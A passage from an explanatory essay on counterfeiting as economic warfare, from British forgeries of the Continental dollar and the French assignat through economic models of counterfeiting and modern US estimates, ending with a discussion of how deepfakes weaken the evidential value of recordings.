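The dollar had depreciated badly, in the ordinary sense of the word, well before 1779. Congress received reports in November 1775 that people were accepting notes only below face value, and by September 1778 a note was worth about a fifth of its face value. Grubb uses "depreciation" only for losses beyond the discount for having to wait for redemption, and by that definition he finds little before 1779.

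The close match in 1778 depends on Grubb's assumption about repayment dates that Congress never set. Philadelphia prices fit less well. They imply that 100 dollars in notes bought only about 12 dollars' worth of goods that year, while his method gives a value of between 21 and 25 dollars. Grubb attributes the gap to the British occupation of the city, which raised prices there more than elsewhere. Forged notes could also account for part of it, but the price figures don't separate the two causes.

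### Congress changes the dates

On 2 January 1779 Congress set a new repayment schedule for all its notes. The states were to redeem 15 million dollars' worth that year and the rest in yearly instalments until 1797. Most notes would now be repaid much sooner. If people had believed the promise, the value of 100 dollars in notes should have risen to about 62 silver dollars, but it kept falling.

Grubb explains the fall by comparing the taxes needed to redeem the notes with earlier colonial taxes. Congress kept printing notes until November, when the total reached 200 million dollars. To redeem that sum on schedule, the states would have had to collect 6.95 dollars from each white inhabitant in 1779 and 4.65 dollars in 1780. In the early 1770s, all colonial taxes had averaged 41 cents a year. Anyone who compared the figures could see that the states would not redeem the notes at face value.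 Congress had also shown that it was willing to change its promises after people had accepted the notes.

In March 1780 Congress changed the terms again, asking the states to bring in nearly all the notes within thirteen months and letting them pay one silver dollar in place of forty paper ones. It also recommended that they stop treating the notes as legal tender. By May 1781 merchants had stopped quoting prices in Continental dollars. Later that year Joseph Plumb Martin, a Connecticut soldier whose memoirs Hatfield quotes, earned one dollar for rounding up people who had escaped from slavery. He was paid 1,200 dollars in paper and spent all of it on a quart of rum.

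### The case against the forgers

Newman and Hatfield give the forgers a larger part in this collapse. *The successful British counterfeiting of American paper money during the American Revolution*, by the numismatist Newman (1959), describes a British campaign of making false notes, encouraging loyalists and criminals to make their own, and boasting about how many there were and how good they looked. According to The E-Sylum's *Paper Money as a Weapon of War* (2025), Newman concluded that the forgeries contributed materially to the rise in prices. Hatfield goes further and writes that the campaign very nearly ended the rebellion.

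In a passage quoted by FEE, a free-market educational foundation, Newman conceded that the only way to measure the effect of the counterfeiting is to look at when the currency lost its value. That timing cannot separate the effect of the forgeries from the effect of Congress's own printing, because Congress issued about four fifths of its notes in 1778 and 1779. It also doesn't rule out that the forgeries contributed, because the Glencairn's cargo and Townsend's report both suggest that the forgers were obtaining better materials in 1779, just as the collapse began.

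Hatfield also cites the death penalty Congress introduced for counterfeiting. The penalty shows that Congress was alarmed, but it had reasons to emphasise the threat. Smoak notes that the dollar had lost 70 percent of its face value by the end of 1777 and that blaming Britain had become politically convenient.

### How many fakes were there?

Nobody knows how many false notes were in circulation. Congress wrote of "large sums" and Franklin of "immense quantities", but neither gave a figure. Hatfield states that at one point there may have been more counterfeit than genuine money in circulation. He gives no date, number or source, and none of the known seizures comes close to supporting the claim.

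Congress had issued about 38 million dollars by the end of 1777. To match that sum, forgers would have needed to pass 3,800 loads as large as the one Farnsworth and Blair carried. Americans surely missed many couriers, and notes could travel by other routes, so the amount seized is only a minimum. Still, an operation thousands of times larger should have left more evidence than a few arrests and one box.

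Even counterfeiting on that scale would leave most of the collapse unexplained. By Adams's rule that extra notes divide the same total value, forgers who doubled the number of notes would have halved the value of each. By March 1780 a Continental dollar was worth a fortieth of its face value, so other causes would have to account for the remaining twentyfold fall. If Grubb is right that people valued the notes as claims on future taxes, forgeries could also have lowered their value by competing with genuine notes for repayment, though that effect would also depend on the number of forgeries.

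Distrust is harder to limit in this way, as Virginia found in 1773, when its treasurer discovered skilful copies of the colony's five-pound notes. Crespo reports that a committee of experts needed two days to find reliable signs of forgery. People suspended cash payments, betting on horse races fell by half, and within two months money had almost stopped circulating.

The Continental dollar did not collapse this suddenly. Americans knew about counterfeits from the beginning and went on using the notes for more than five years. In May 1777, after Abigail Adams received a counterfeit New Hampshire note, her husband told her to refuse all paper money except that of Massachusetts and Congress. The following year, New York officials arrested two men for passing counterfeit thirty- and forty-dollar Continental notes. Minutes reproduced by croton.news show that the officials then invited anyone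 the pair had cheated to exchange the fakes for good money.

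## Did British forgeries bring down the French assignat?

The surviving evidence is better for a British operation against French revolutionary money than for one against the Continental dollar. In 1793 and 1794 English mills made paper for forging assignats, the notes France used to pay its debts and later its armies. By early 1796 even genuine assignats were nearly worthless, and writers have disagreed since the 1870s about how much the forgers were to blame.

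The assignat began as a claim on land. In November 1789 the National Assembly, France's new parliament, seized the Catholic Church's property to deal with the debts that had bankrupted the monarchy. In December it issued the first assignats, bonds that paid 5 percent interest and that the state's creditors could exchange for the land, according to World History Encyclopedia. In 1790 the Assembly turned them into paper money and promised to keep no more than 1.2 billion livres in circulation. (The livre was nearly equal to the later franc.) The state auctioned the land for assignats or gold and burned the notes it received. The economist Louis Rouanet explains in the Macro Musings podcast episode *Bryan Cutsinger and Louis Rouanet on the Politics and Dynamics of Hyperinflation* that this kept the notes near face value as long as the land was worth as much as all the notes together. But the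 government kept printing. The total issue had passed 45 billion, White reports in *Fiat Money Inflation in France*, by the time officials broke and burned the printing equipment in a Paris square on 18 February 1796.

### Forgers before the war

Forgers were copying assignats well before Britain and France went to war in February 1793. The Assembly heard about one operation on 3 May 1791, in Rewbell and Voidel's *Rapport par M. Voidel sur une fabrication de faux assignats*. That July, the deputy Cernon announced that somebody was forging the 2,000-livre note. His speech appears in Camus, Roussillou and colleagues' *Discussion d'une motion de M. Camus au sujet des faux assignats*, with a numbered list of the forgers' mistakes. The false notes were slightly too small, the king's face was wrong, and the N in the abbreviation for "number" was backwards.

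Cernon did not mention a foreign power. The authorities had already caught an earlier group that had made a few crude notes. The choice of the 2,000-livre note also suggests that the forgers were ordinary criminals, because it paid the most for each successful fraud.

### Paper from Haughton Castle and Dartford

William Playfair, a Scottish engineer who pioneered the statistical chart, wanted Britain to forge assignats as an act of war. According to The American Interest's *An Agent of Influence* (2009), he later complained that Britain should have taken his advice in 1791 and made "war upon the credit of France instead of combating her troops". He also published an estimate of how much counterfeit money the plan would need.

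Playfair expected the assignat to lose value because of the quantity of notes issued. The title page of his *A general view of the actual force and resources of France* (1793) lists a table of the depreciation of assignats "arising from their increase in quantity". The book describes France in January 1793, before the war with Britain, so the increase must have come almost entirely from the French government's presses.

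The main witness to the British operation is Sir John Swinburne, a member of Parliament who opposed it. He wrote in a memorandum that William Pitt's government had "an immense number of assignats" made in England in 1793 and 1794. The notes entered France from Flanders and through the coast of Brittany, where they were meant for royalist rebels. Mills Archive's *English paper mills and forged French currency* (2019) identifies the papermakers as William Smith at Haughton Castle in Northumberland and John Finch at Dartford in Kent. It dates the memorandum to 1773, which must be a misprint.

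Swinburne learned some of this from the foreman at Haughton, who was in a good position to know about the paper but less likely to know what happened to the finished notes. Somebody also told Swinburne that Playfair ran the work from London. Collectors later found a paper mould at Haughton with the watermark of a bank that Playfair founded in 1797. The mould connects Playfair with the mill, but it doesn't show that he was in charge there four years earlier.

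Other reports support the two routes. The Duke of York, who led the British army on the Continent, reportedly paid his troops in false assignats. The American Interest reports that in 1795 the British gave trunkloads of the forgeries to the French exiles who landed at Quiberon, in Brittany. The case for a state operation is therefore fairly strong, but none of these accounts estimates the total, and Swinburne refers only to an "immense number."

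### Exiles and rebels

French royalists in exile forged assignats too. The Count of Artois, a brother of Louis XVI who later became king, ordered paper from a mill at Albury Park in Surrey. He kept changing the watermark because the French government altered its notes whenever it discovered the copies. He visited the mill at least once, according to an account quoted by Mills Archive.

Exiled priests in London printed notes nearly identical to the real ones, according to the historian Rebecca Spang's *Stuff and Money in the Time of the French Revolution*. White describes cargoes of well-engraved forgeries that the royalist commander Joseph de Puisaye sent through the Breton ports.

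The British government supplied some royalists and tolerated others, so a false note found in Brittany could have come from either group. Rebels in western France also issued notes in the name of the king's son and forced people to accept them. These notes were a rival currency rather than counterfeits, since they were not presented as the Republic's money.

### The chief verifier's warning

On 18 July 1793 the official who examined suspect notes published a warning, *Le Vérificateur en chef des Assignats à ses Concitoyens* ("The Chief Verifier of Assignats to his Fellow Citizens"). He wrote that a new workshop in England was issuing false 5-livre notes. He thought the Republic's enemies wanted both to discredit the assignats and to enrich themselves.

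The notes arrived from abroad, either in sheets of ten or already cut. The verifier had seen notes from four printing plates, and their shared mistakes suggested a single workshop. In the embossed stamp, the engraver had left too little room for the x in "Gatteaux", so the letter looked like a capital I. The o in one signature was closed when it should have been slightly open at the top. Another sign, five raised dots, also appeared on some genuine notes. A clerk with time and good light could check for these signs, but a market trader would have struggled to.

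The warning is good evidence of organised forgery abroad. The verifier did not explain how he had traced the notes to England, and he did not accuse the British government by name. He reported "numerous" foreign workshops making 200- and 300-livre notes but did not say how many false notes there were. He asked citizens to stop every suspect note and have the authorities send it to him, and he trusted that publicity would protect the Republic.

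### Cambon's count

Five months later Pierre-Joseph Cambon, who managed the Republic's finances, gave the only figure based on a count of actual notes. His speech of 24 December 1793 to the Convention, the parliament of the time, was printed in 1913 as *Rapport, présenté par Cambron, témoignant de la conspiration de Pitt*. Cambon reported that among 400 million livres' worth of withdrawn notes issued under the king, the government had found less than one million in forgeries, or under a quarter of one percent.

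The true share was probably higher. Officials would have missed the best forgeries, and people who knew they held a false note had good reason not to hand it in. Cambon was also defending the currency, and he spoke before the second of the two years in which Swinburne places the British operation. But his sample was large. *The Origins of Contemporary France*, by the nineteenth-century historian Hippolyte Taine, puts the royal notes the government called in at 1.5 billion livres, so Cambon's count covered more than a quarter of them. For forgeries to have made up a quarter of the total, he would have had to miss at least 99 out of every 100 forgeries.

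Cambon acknowledged that forgeries existed. The Swiss had sent him one so badly made that he doubted a whole ream would fetch two liards, a trivial sum. He accused Pitt of planting newspaper stories that London had several forgery workshops and that 300-livre assignats sold there for three and a half shillings. In another newspaper's report of the speech, that price was for a ream, as in the New York advertisement for counterfeit dollars. Cambon believed that Pitt wanted to ruin French credit in Switzerland and Geneva, and he considered the rumour a more serious attack than the forgeries themselves.

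### Dillaye against White

The forgeries became a political question in the United States eighty years later. During the Civil War the federal government issued "greenbacks", paper money that holders could not exchange for gold on demand, and in the 1870s Americans argued over whether to issue more. In April 1876 Andrew Dickson White, the president of Cornell University, read a paper on the assignats to members of Congress. He blamed their collapse on over-issue and wanted his audience to draw the same conclusion about greenbacks. Supporters reprinted the paper for election campaigns. In August 1896, when the dispute had moved on to silver coinage, White wrote a new preface for his *Fiat Money in France*, warning that whoever controlled the currency in Washington could use it to manipulate the price of everything.

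Stephen Dillaye answered White's paper in 1877 with *Assignats and mandats*, which its subtitle calls "a true history". If foreign forgers had ruined the assignat, its failure was no argument against carefully issued government paper money. Dillaye's central claim, reprinted in The E-Sylum's *More on False and Forged Assignats* (2018), was that seventeen workshops in London employed 400 men to make false assignats. By May 1795, he wrote, 12 to 15 billion francs' worth of the forgeries were in circulation, so well made that only close examination could expose them.

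White accepted that the forgery was on an enormous scale, that most of the fakes came from London and that ordinary people could not detect them. He even repeated General Lazare Hoche's claim to have seized more than 10 billion francs' worth at once. Hoche commanded the army that defeated the Quiberon landing, so these may have been the exiles' trunkloads. But 10 billion in 300-livre notes would have been 33 million notes, far more than a few trunks could hold, and the sum seems implausible even in much larger notes. The seized notes also could not have raised prices unless they had circulated first.

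### Comparing the totals

White's figures for the last nine months of the assignat can be used to test Dillaye's claim. The last column multiplies the number of genuine notes by their price to give their total value in gold.

| Date | Genuine notes in circulation (billions) | Gold value of 100 francs in notes | Gold value of all genuine notes (millions of francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of May 1795 | 10 | about 4 | 400 |
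| End of July 1795 | 14 | 2.7 | 380 |
| February 1796 | almost 40 | 0.35 | 140 |

If Dillaye was right, more than half of the notes in France in May 1795 were false. The workforce he described could have printed them. Producing 12 billion livres in 300-livre notes would have taken 40 million notes, or about 140 per man per working day since the start of the war. Passing them would have been much harder, because agents had to put more false notes into circulation than the French government had put genuine ones, and they couldn't do it by paying soldiers and suppliers as the treasury did.

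Even then, the forgeries would explain only a small part of the loss. By John Adams's rule, 12 to 15 billion in fakes on top of 10 billion in genuine notes would have cut the value of each note by 55 to 60 percent. Without the fakes, 100 francs in notes would have been worth 9 or 10 francs in gold instead of 4, so the French government would still have been responsible for a fall of about 90 percent.

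Over-issue alone doesn't explain the figures either. Between May and February the number of genuine notes quadrupled, which by Adams's rule should have reduced the value of 100 francs in notes from 4 gold francs to 1, but it fell to about a third of a gold franc. Assuming there were no forgeries in May, about 75 billion francs' worth, nearly twice the genuine total, would have had to enter circulation by February to account for the difference. No one has proposed a figure close to that. A simpler explanation is that people expected the notes to lose value and hurried to spend them, so each note changed hands more often.

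### Why people stopped holding assignats

*Assignats or Death*, a paper by Bryan Cutsinger, Rouanet and Josh Ingber, connects that change in behaviour with French politics. Cutsinger and Rouanet discuss the paper on Macro Musings. From 1793 the Jacobins, the radical party that ruled during the Terror, banned trade in gold, fixed prices and punished people who refused assignats. The state also confiscated the estates of nobles who had fled, which gave it more land to back the notes. The assignat recovered some of its value for a time. This recovery is hard to reconcile with Dillaye's account, because it happened when, according to Swinburne, the British were pouring forgeries into France.

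The assignat was still worth 31 percent of its face value in August 1794, just after the execution of the Jacobin leader Robespierre. The government then lifted most of the controls, and by the following April the assignat had fallen to 8 percent. Prices later rose by more than 50 percent a month, the usual threshold for hyperinflation.

The economists compared inflation with how much the assignats in circulation could buy, to find out when people became less willing to hold them. At any given rate of inflation, people normally hold a fairly predictable amount of money. That relationship shifted abruptly in the summer of 1795, after the Jacobins lost a violent uprising in Paris in which the crowd demanded "assignats at par". It disappeared that November, when a new government, the Directory, took power. The economists argue that each Jacobin defeat made the state less likely to honour its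 notes, because the Jacobins had been committed to the assignat. Prices of government bonds rose at the same time, which suggests that investors expected the state to sacrifice the notes to pay its bondholders.

The dates do not entirely rule out forgery as a contributing cause, since the exiles brought their trunkloads of forged assignats to Quiberon that same summer. But forgeries would not have made government bonds more attractive, and the second break came months after the landing failed.

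Antipa, in *The fiscal roots of hyperinflation*, also mainly blames the French state, whose finances were unsustainable and which printed money to cover its deficits. The Banque de France, which published her analysis, points out that during these wars Britain also used paper money that holders could not exchange for metal, but only France had hyperinflation.

Spang is less willing to treat the episode as a lesson about printing too much money. She describes White's account as a barely coded message for future lawmakers, and thinks the weakness of the revolutionary state mattered as much as economic laws. The state never gained a monopoly on issuing money, and thousands of towns, manufacturers and banks issued their own small notes. Her argument suggests that the forgers played a modest role, since a government that could not control its own towns' notes was unlikely to keep out foreign forgeries.

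In *The Role of Assignats during the French Revolution*, Brezis and Crouzet (1995) compare the episode with the German hyperinflation of the 1920s and suggest that both are still so well remembered because they accompanied great political and social upheavals.

### A useful enemy

A shopper in Paris could see that bread cost more, but not how many notes were in circulation or who had printed them. A government could therefore blame forgers for as much of the rise as it liked, and the excuse was believable because some forgeries did exist. Congress had used the same excuse for the Continental dollar. The liar's dividend works in a similar way, because the existence of fakes makes a false denial more believable.

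French politicians blamed hoarders as well. According to Rouanet, many politicians expected prices to double if the number of notes doubled. When prices rose further, they took the difference as proof that farmers were hoarding food or bankers were hoarding gold. In August 1793 the Convention passed a law that punished anyone who sold assignats below face value with twenty years in chains.

Blaming forgers was riskier than blaming farmers, because if the government announced that the country was full of false notes, people might refuse the genuine ones too. Cambon's speech avoided this problem by blaming Pitt for the rumours while insisting that there were hardly any forgeries. He promised that within a month the Republic's paper would have more credit than its enemies' banknotes. By White's count, the Convention issued more than 3 billion livres in assignats that year, over 3,000 times the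 value of the forgeries Cambon admitted finding.

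## How do fakes lower the value of genuine money?

Franklin blamed British forgeries both for adding to the quantity of American money and for making people doubt it. In a passage reprinted in the American Numismatic Association's *Economic Warfare*, he wrote that the fakes had spread through all the states "before the fraud was detected". The extra notes could therefore have raised prices before people began to doubt the money.

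### A hundred genuine notes and ten fakes

Suppose a town has 100 genuine $100 notes, and forgers add 10 fakes that nobody notices. People now have 110 notes to spend on the same goods. If they spend them as quickly as before, prices rise by 10 percent, and each note buys about 91 percent of what it used to.

Now suppose the townspeople learn that 10 of the 110 notes are fake, but cannot tell which. Each note has a 100 in 110 chance of being genuine, and a fake becomes worthless once somebody identifies it, so a $100 note is worth about $91 on average. Someone who could not afford to lose $100 would offer less.

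Once people find the fakes and stop taking them, only the 100 genuine notes remain in use and prices fall back to where they were. Each genuine note regains its old purchasing power and each fake buys nothing, so the average over all 110 notes is still 91 percent, and the two losses do not add up to 18 percent. Discovery mainly changes who bears the loss. Everyone who holds money loses a little while the fakes pass unnoticed, but afterwards the whole loss falls on the ten people left with false notes.

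Distrust does further damage only if it changes what people do. They may spend time examining notes, hold on to genuine ones or refuse to trade. If a rumour convinces them that half of all $100 notes are fake, they may offer only $50 for one.

### Why good notes disappear

Some holders may know that their notes are genuine because they got them directly from the treasury. They will not want to spend a good $100 note as if it were worth $91, so they keep it until they find someone who can tell it is genuine. Meanwhile, forgers keep spending their fakes, so fakes make up a growing share of the notes in circulation.

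| Genuine notes still circulating | Fakes | Share that are fake | Average value of a $100 note of unknown quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9% | $91 |
| 50 | 10 | 17% | $83 |
| 30 | 10 | 25% | $75 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | $50 |

The fall in value gives other holders of good notes a stronger reason to withdraw theirs. This is adverse selection, and the economist George Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that it can destroy a market. His example was used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The owner of a car knows how good it is, but the buyer knows only the average quality of the cars on sale.

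In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and buyers value any car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. Suppose the best car is worth $2,000 to its owner. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average value to buyers falls to about $560. At every price, the cars on offer are worth on average only three quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold. Yet if everyone could see the quality, every car could go to someone who valued it more than its owner did. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives out as well as the money that cheats take.

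Banknotes are less vulnerable than cars. Akerlof pointed out that trade survives if owner and buyer are equally uncertain about the quality of a particular car. Most people who hold a banknote took it without examining it, so they know no more about it than the next person will and have no reason to keep it back. A car owner who cannot get a fair price can also keep driving the car, whereas a banknote is useless until its owner spends it. Holding on to a good note makes sense only if the owner expects to find someone who will recognise it as genuine, such as a money changer or a tax office with trained staff.

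### Does bad money always drive out good?

The older name for this pattern is Gresham's law, the claim that bad money drives out good. The economist Henry Macleod named it in 1858 after Thomas Gresham, a merchant who had told Queen Elizabeth I that debasing English silver had sent the country's gold abroad.

In *The Tale of Gresham's Law* (2005), Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland economists Dutu, Nosal and Rocheteau offer two explanations for why bad money drives out good. In the first, coin B contains 90 percent as much silver as coin A. Traders free to set their own prices would give about 1.11 B coins for one A coin. But if the law makes both worth a dollar, anyone with ten A coins can melt them and have the silver struck into eleven B coins, with a little left over. The A coins disappear from circulation because people know exactly how much silver they contain.

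The other explanation is that people cannot tell the coins apart. In the early 1390s the Duchess of Brabant set up a mint to copy the coins of her rival, the Count of Flanders, using slightly less metal. One of the count's officials complained that the difference was so subtle that "simple people" mistook one for the other. Akerlof thought the comparison between lemons and Gresham's law was "instructive, but not complete", because he presumed that both parties could tell good money from bad. In the Brabant case they could not, so the comparison fits much better.

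Rolnick and Weber (1983), in *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy*, denied that the law exists. They found many episodes in which good and bad money circulated together because people adjusted the price. During and after the Civil War, for example, Californians went on using gold and accepted greenbacks only at a discount. Large denominations usually stayed in use at a premium. Small ones tended to vanish if their official value was too low, since working out a premium on every small coin is more trouble than it is worth.

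In *Gresham's Law*, the economist George Selgin replied that California's authorities had refused to enforce the federal law that made greenbacks legal tender. In his view, Gresham's law applies when governments punish people for treating bad money as worth less than good. Selgin writes that when Congress declared anyone who refused its notes at face value an enemy of the country, it merely ended open trading in gold and silver coin. He also objects that Rolnick and Weber left out debasement, the case early writers on the subject had in mind.

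Despite their titles, the two sides agree that two kinds of money can both circulate if people can tell them apart and may price them as they like. Poland's separate values for good and bad tympfs relied on this. A good forgery prevents such pricing, because people can't discount a note unless they know it is fake. They can still discount or refuse a whole class of notes, such as one denomination or issue, but then the genuine notes in that class lose value too.

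### When is it worth checking a note?

Checking a note is worth it when the share of fakes times the note's face value exceeds the cost of the check. In the town with 10 fakes among 110 notes, a person who takes a $100 note without looking loses about $9 on average. If her time is worth $30 an hour, a five-minute test costs $2.50 and is worth doing. If one note in 10,000 is fake, the average loss is one cent, which is worth just over a second of her time.

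This rule assumes that a check catches every fake and that anyone who accepts a fake loses its full value. Neither is quite true. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, point out that a person loses money only if the note is false, she fails to notice, and the next person or bank does notice. In symbols, her expected loss is

κ × (1 − *v*) × δ × Δ

where κ is the share of fakes, *v* the chance that her own check catches one, δ the chance that somebody catches it when she tries to spend it, and Δ the face value. She chooses how carefully to look by weighing this loss against the effort.

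The third factor, δ, gives people more reason to check notes when they expect others to check. A fake that nobody else will catch is as useful to a shopkeeper as a genuine note. In the example town, if she does not check at all and the next person catches one fake in five, her expected loss on a $100 note is $1.82. If the next person catches nine in ten, her expected loss is $8.18, although the number of fakes has not changed. Quercioli and Smith call this a "hot potato" game. A shopkeeper who thinks a rumour of forgery is nonsense may still start examining notes, because her suppliers believe it and will examine hers.

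### Forgers against checkers

Models of counterfeiting need to account for the number of forgers as well as how carefully people check their money. In *A model of money counterfeits*, Lengwiler (1997) treats the problem as a game between a central bank and a forger. The bank chooses a note design to limit printing costs and the public's losses from fakes. The forger then chooses whatever brings the highest expected return. Lengwiler finds that there will be either no counterfeiting or a great deal, depending mainly on the note's face value.

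A simplified example shows why half-measures may be pointless. Suppose a forger can make and pass a fake $20 note for $8. He still profits if a new security feature raises his cost to $12, and stops only if it raises his cost above $20. A central bank will therefore either pay for enough security to deter him or save its money and tolerate the fakes.

Counterfeiting of the dollar is low but has never stopped, which fits Quercioli and Smith's model better. In that model, forgers keep entering as long as forging is profitable, and the public decides how carefully to check its money. When there are more fakes, people check more carefully, so fewer fakes pass and forging becomes less profitable. Counterfeiting settles at a limited level above zero, where forgers just break even.

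The model predicts few fakes of very small notes, which don't repay the cost of forging them, and few of very large ones, which people examine too carefully. Data from the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, fit the prediction for small notes. From 1990 to 2007, the yearly number of fakes found in circulation averaged about 2 for every million genuine $1 notes and 72 for every million genuine $20 notes. No dollar note is large enough to test the prediction for large notes, but the 500-euro note was. It had less than a tenth as many fakes per genuine note as the 200-euro note.

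The spread of scanners and colour printers was close to an experiment in what happens when faking becomes cheap. Digital methods accounted for 14 percent of the false $20 notes found in circulation in 1995 and over 98 percent by 2004. Quercioli and Smith report that the number of fakes found in circulation, as a share of all notes, had risen 75 percent since 1970, and they think cheap digital production was the main cause. But the share had started very low, and Americans went on using cash as before.

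In the 1970s, Canada introduced multicoloured notes that few forgers could print. The share of false notes found in circulation fell by between 93 and 99 percent, depending on the denomination, but the effect was temporary.

Some economists have asked whether the threat of forgery alone could do harm. Nosal and Wallace, in *A model of (the threat of) counterfeiting*, conclude that people will not use money at all if fakes are cheap enough to make. Li and Rocheteau (2010) dispute this in *On the Threat of Counterfeiting*. In their model, people keep using money however cheap fakes are, but the threat of forgery can still reduce what money buys, even if nobody forges any. Both results are theoretical, but cash remained in use after colour printers spread, which gives more support to Li and Rocheteau.

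### One note in 80,000

The best recent estimate of how much counterfeit money circulates in the United States comes from *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (2025), by Ruth Judson, an economist at the Federal Reserve. She concludes that there is about one fake for every 80,000 genuine notes, worth some $15 million in all. Her upper limit is about one in 40,000, or $30 million.

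Nobody can count the fakes still in circulation, so Judson estimated the total in two ways. The first uses the surplus and worn notes that banks send to the Federal Reserve, whose staff found 7.6 suspected fakes per million $100 notes processed in 2023. Judson multiplied that rate by the number of $100 notes in the country. Nobody knows how many are abroad, so she tried foreign shares from 40 to 80 percent and got between $2.8 million and $8.5 million in fake $100 notes. Smaller denominations added about $1 million. These figures are a minimum because shops and commercial banks catch most fakes before they reach the Federal Reserve.

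The Secret Service, which receives fakes from across the country, recorded $102 million of them in the 2023 financial year, but most of those notes were never in circulation at the same time. Investigators told Judson that a fake rarely survives more than a couple of transactions and lasts about a month. If so, only about a twelfth of the year's total, or $8.5 million, was in use at any moment. If fakes lasted three months, the figure would be about $25 million.

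Both methods miss forgeries that nobody detects. Judson assumes that the Federal Reserve catches every fake it receives. The "Supernote", a fake $100 note printed on bleached $1 notes, is the hardest test of that assumption. Quercioli and Smith attribute it to North Korea and write that commercial banks cannot detect it.

In 2006 the US Treasury estimated that one note in 10,000 was fake, eight times the share that Judson finds. Part of this drop is a real decline in the share of fakes. In 1996 the Federal Reserve was finding 57 fakes in every million $100 notes, more than seven times the 2023 rate, and the steepest fall came as newer, more secure notes replaced the old ones. The total value of US currency more than quadrupled after 2000, while the value of fakes passed each year rose about two and a half times. The rest of the drop reflects better information, which makes Judson more confident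 than the Treasury was that fakes do not last long.

With one note in 80,000 fake, the expected loss from accepting a $100 note unchecked is an eighth of a cent. For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, a check would have to take less than a fifth of a second to be worthwhile, which helps explain why people hardly look. Nearly 90 percent of the false notes of $20 and below are poor copies that Judson thinks anyone with a little training could spot, and they pass only because recipients barely look at them. Some shops tell their staff to accept suspicious notes because a fight at the till would cost more than the loss.

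### What an attacker would have to achieve

An attacker would struggle even to make Americans check their money. If a careful check takes five seconds, it costs about 4 cents at the same wage, so checking a $100 note would be worthwhile only if at least one in 2,400 were fake. That is more than 30 times Judson's estimate, or about $500 million in fakes circulating at once. If each fake lasted a month, the attacker would have to replace them all every month. According to Judson and Porter (2003), in *Estimating the Worldwide Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency*, making and distributing a good fake $100 note could cost more than $50, so the monthly bill might exceed $250 million. A rich government could afford that, but passing the notes would be harder, because people who have taken one bad batch become wary of whoever supplied it, and the fakes have to go to ever more places.

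If a counterfeiter succeeded in flooding the currency with fakes, people would start checking their money, and the fakes would circulate for less time than before. Such a flood tends to be self-defeating as long as people can spot most forgeries with a five-second look.

Distrust lasts longer when ordinary people cannot tell whether a note is genuine, as with Virginia's five-pound notes in 1773. A shopkeeper can then only accept a note or refuse it. If she pays $80 for goods she sells for $100, she gains on average by accepting unknown notes as long as fewer than one in five is fake. With 10 fakes among 110 notes, she keeps trading. But if people who know their notes are good withdraw more than 60 of the 100 genuine ones from circulation, the share of fakes passes one in five and she stops. This adverse selection can halt her trade even if the attacker adds no more fakes.

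When people refuse banknotes for fear of fakes, they can also prolong that fear, because they stop finding out how many notes are genuine. A town might go on believing that a third of its money is counterfeit long after the forgers have left.

The formal models give less support to the idea of permanent distrust. Lengwiler's game typically has only one stable outcome for a given note, and Quercioli and Smith's model always does, so a temporary flood should have a temporary effect. In both models, forgers want a profit. A government at war can forge at a loss, and public caution would not stop it, but the distrust would last only as long as the government kept paying for the forgeries. For distrust to last longer, the government would have to make forgery permanently cheaper for everyone or checking permanently harder. Otherwise, people would have to keep refusing notes without learning that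 most of them were good, and the issuer would have to be unable to offer a quick test or exchange old notes for new ones.

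## Does the same logic hold for news and records?

People use a record to judge whether a particular claim is true, whereas a banknote has a face value that doubt can reduce. The damage that fake records do therefore depends on the claim as well as on the number of fakes.

### How much does a video prove?

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a minister took a bribe, and then a video appears that shows him pocketing the money. How far the video should change her mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If 40 percent of such bribes end up on video, and an innocent minister has a 1 in 200 chance of appearing in a video like this, the video is 80 times more likely if he is guilty.

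A chance of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 80 gives odds of 80 to 4, or about 95 percent. Suppose AI makes such videos so cheap that an innocent minister has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing in one. The ratio falls to 4, so the odds become 4 to 4, and the same video raises the voter's estimate only to 50 percent. The video may be genuine, but she cannot tell it from a fake. If she then finds a second, independent source with a ratio of 4, such as a bank statement, the odds rise to 16 to 4, or 80 percent.

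Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, analysed this loss in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He argued that deepfakes, which are realistic recordings made with machine learning, reduce the amount of information that videos carry. As the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris explains in *Real Fakes* (2022), Fallis compared deepfakes to harmless king snakes that look almost the same as venomous coral snakes. Where both live, the coral snake's distinctive colouring is weaker evidence of venom, even though the coral snake is just as venomous.

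The expense of making fakes used to limit their number. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people trust video partly because it was slow and expensive to fake, whereas anyone can invent a sketch or a spoken statement.

Harris argues that fakes can do this damage before anyone makes them. If a currency were very easy to forge, the look of a note would be poor evidence that it was genuine, even if nobody had forged one yet. But he doesn't think the ability to make fakes is enough to ruin a record, since anyone can lie and people still learn from what others tell them. He thinks the damage depends on how likely convincing fakes are to appear, which depends on whether people want to make them and whether others will remove them. A video of a politician using a slur is therefore weaker evidence than a video of the same politician saying a platitude, because hardly anyone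 would bother to fake the platitude.

### Recordings as a check on witnesses

Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Canada, worries more that people will stop believing recordings than that they will believe fakes. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), she argues that recordings also make it safer to believe what people say. In 1974, President Nixon's aides were assuring the public that he had known nothing about the Watergate cover-up. Then he had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks.

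Rini thinks the possibility of a recording matters even more than actual recordings, because anyone who may have been taped has a reason to tell the truth. After President Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey in 2017, Comey gave a damaging account of the reasons. Trump hinted that he might have tapes of their conversations, but none appeared. Many observers took this as support for Comey. Rini points out that Comey knew about Nixon's tapes and so had good reason to be truthful.

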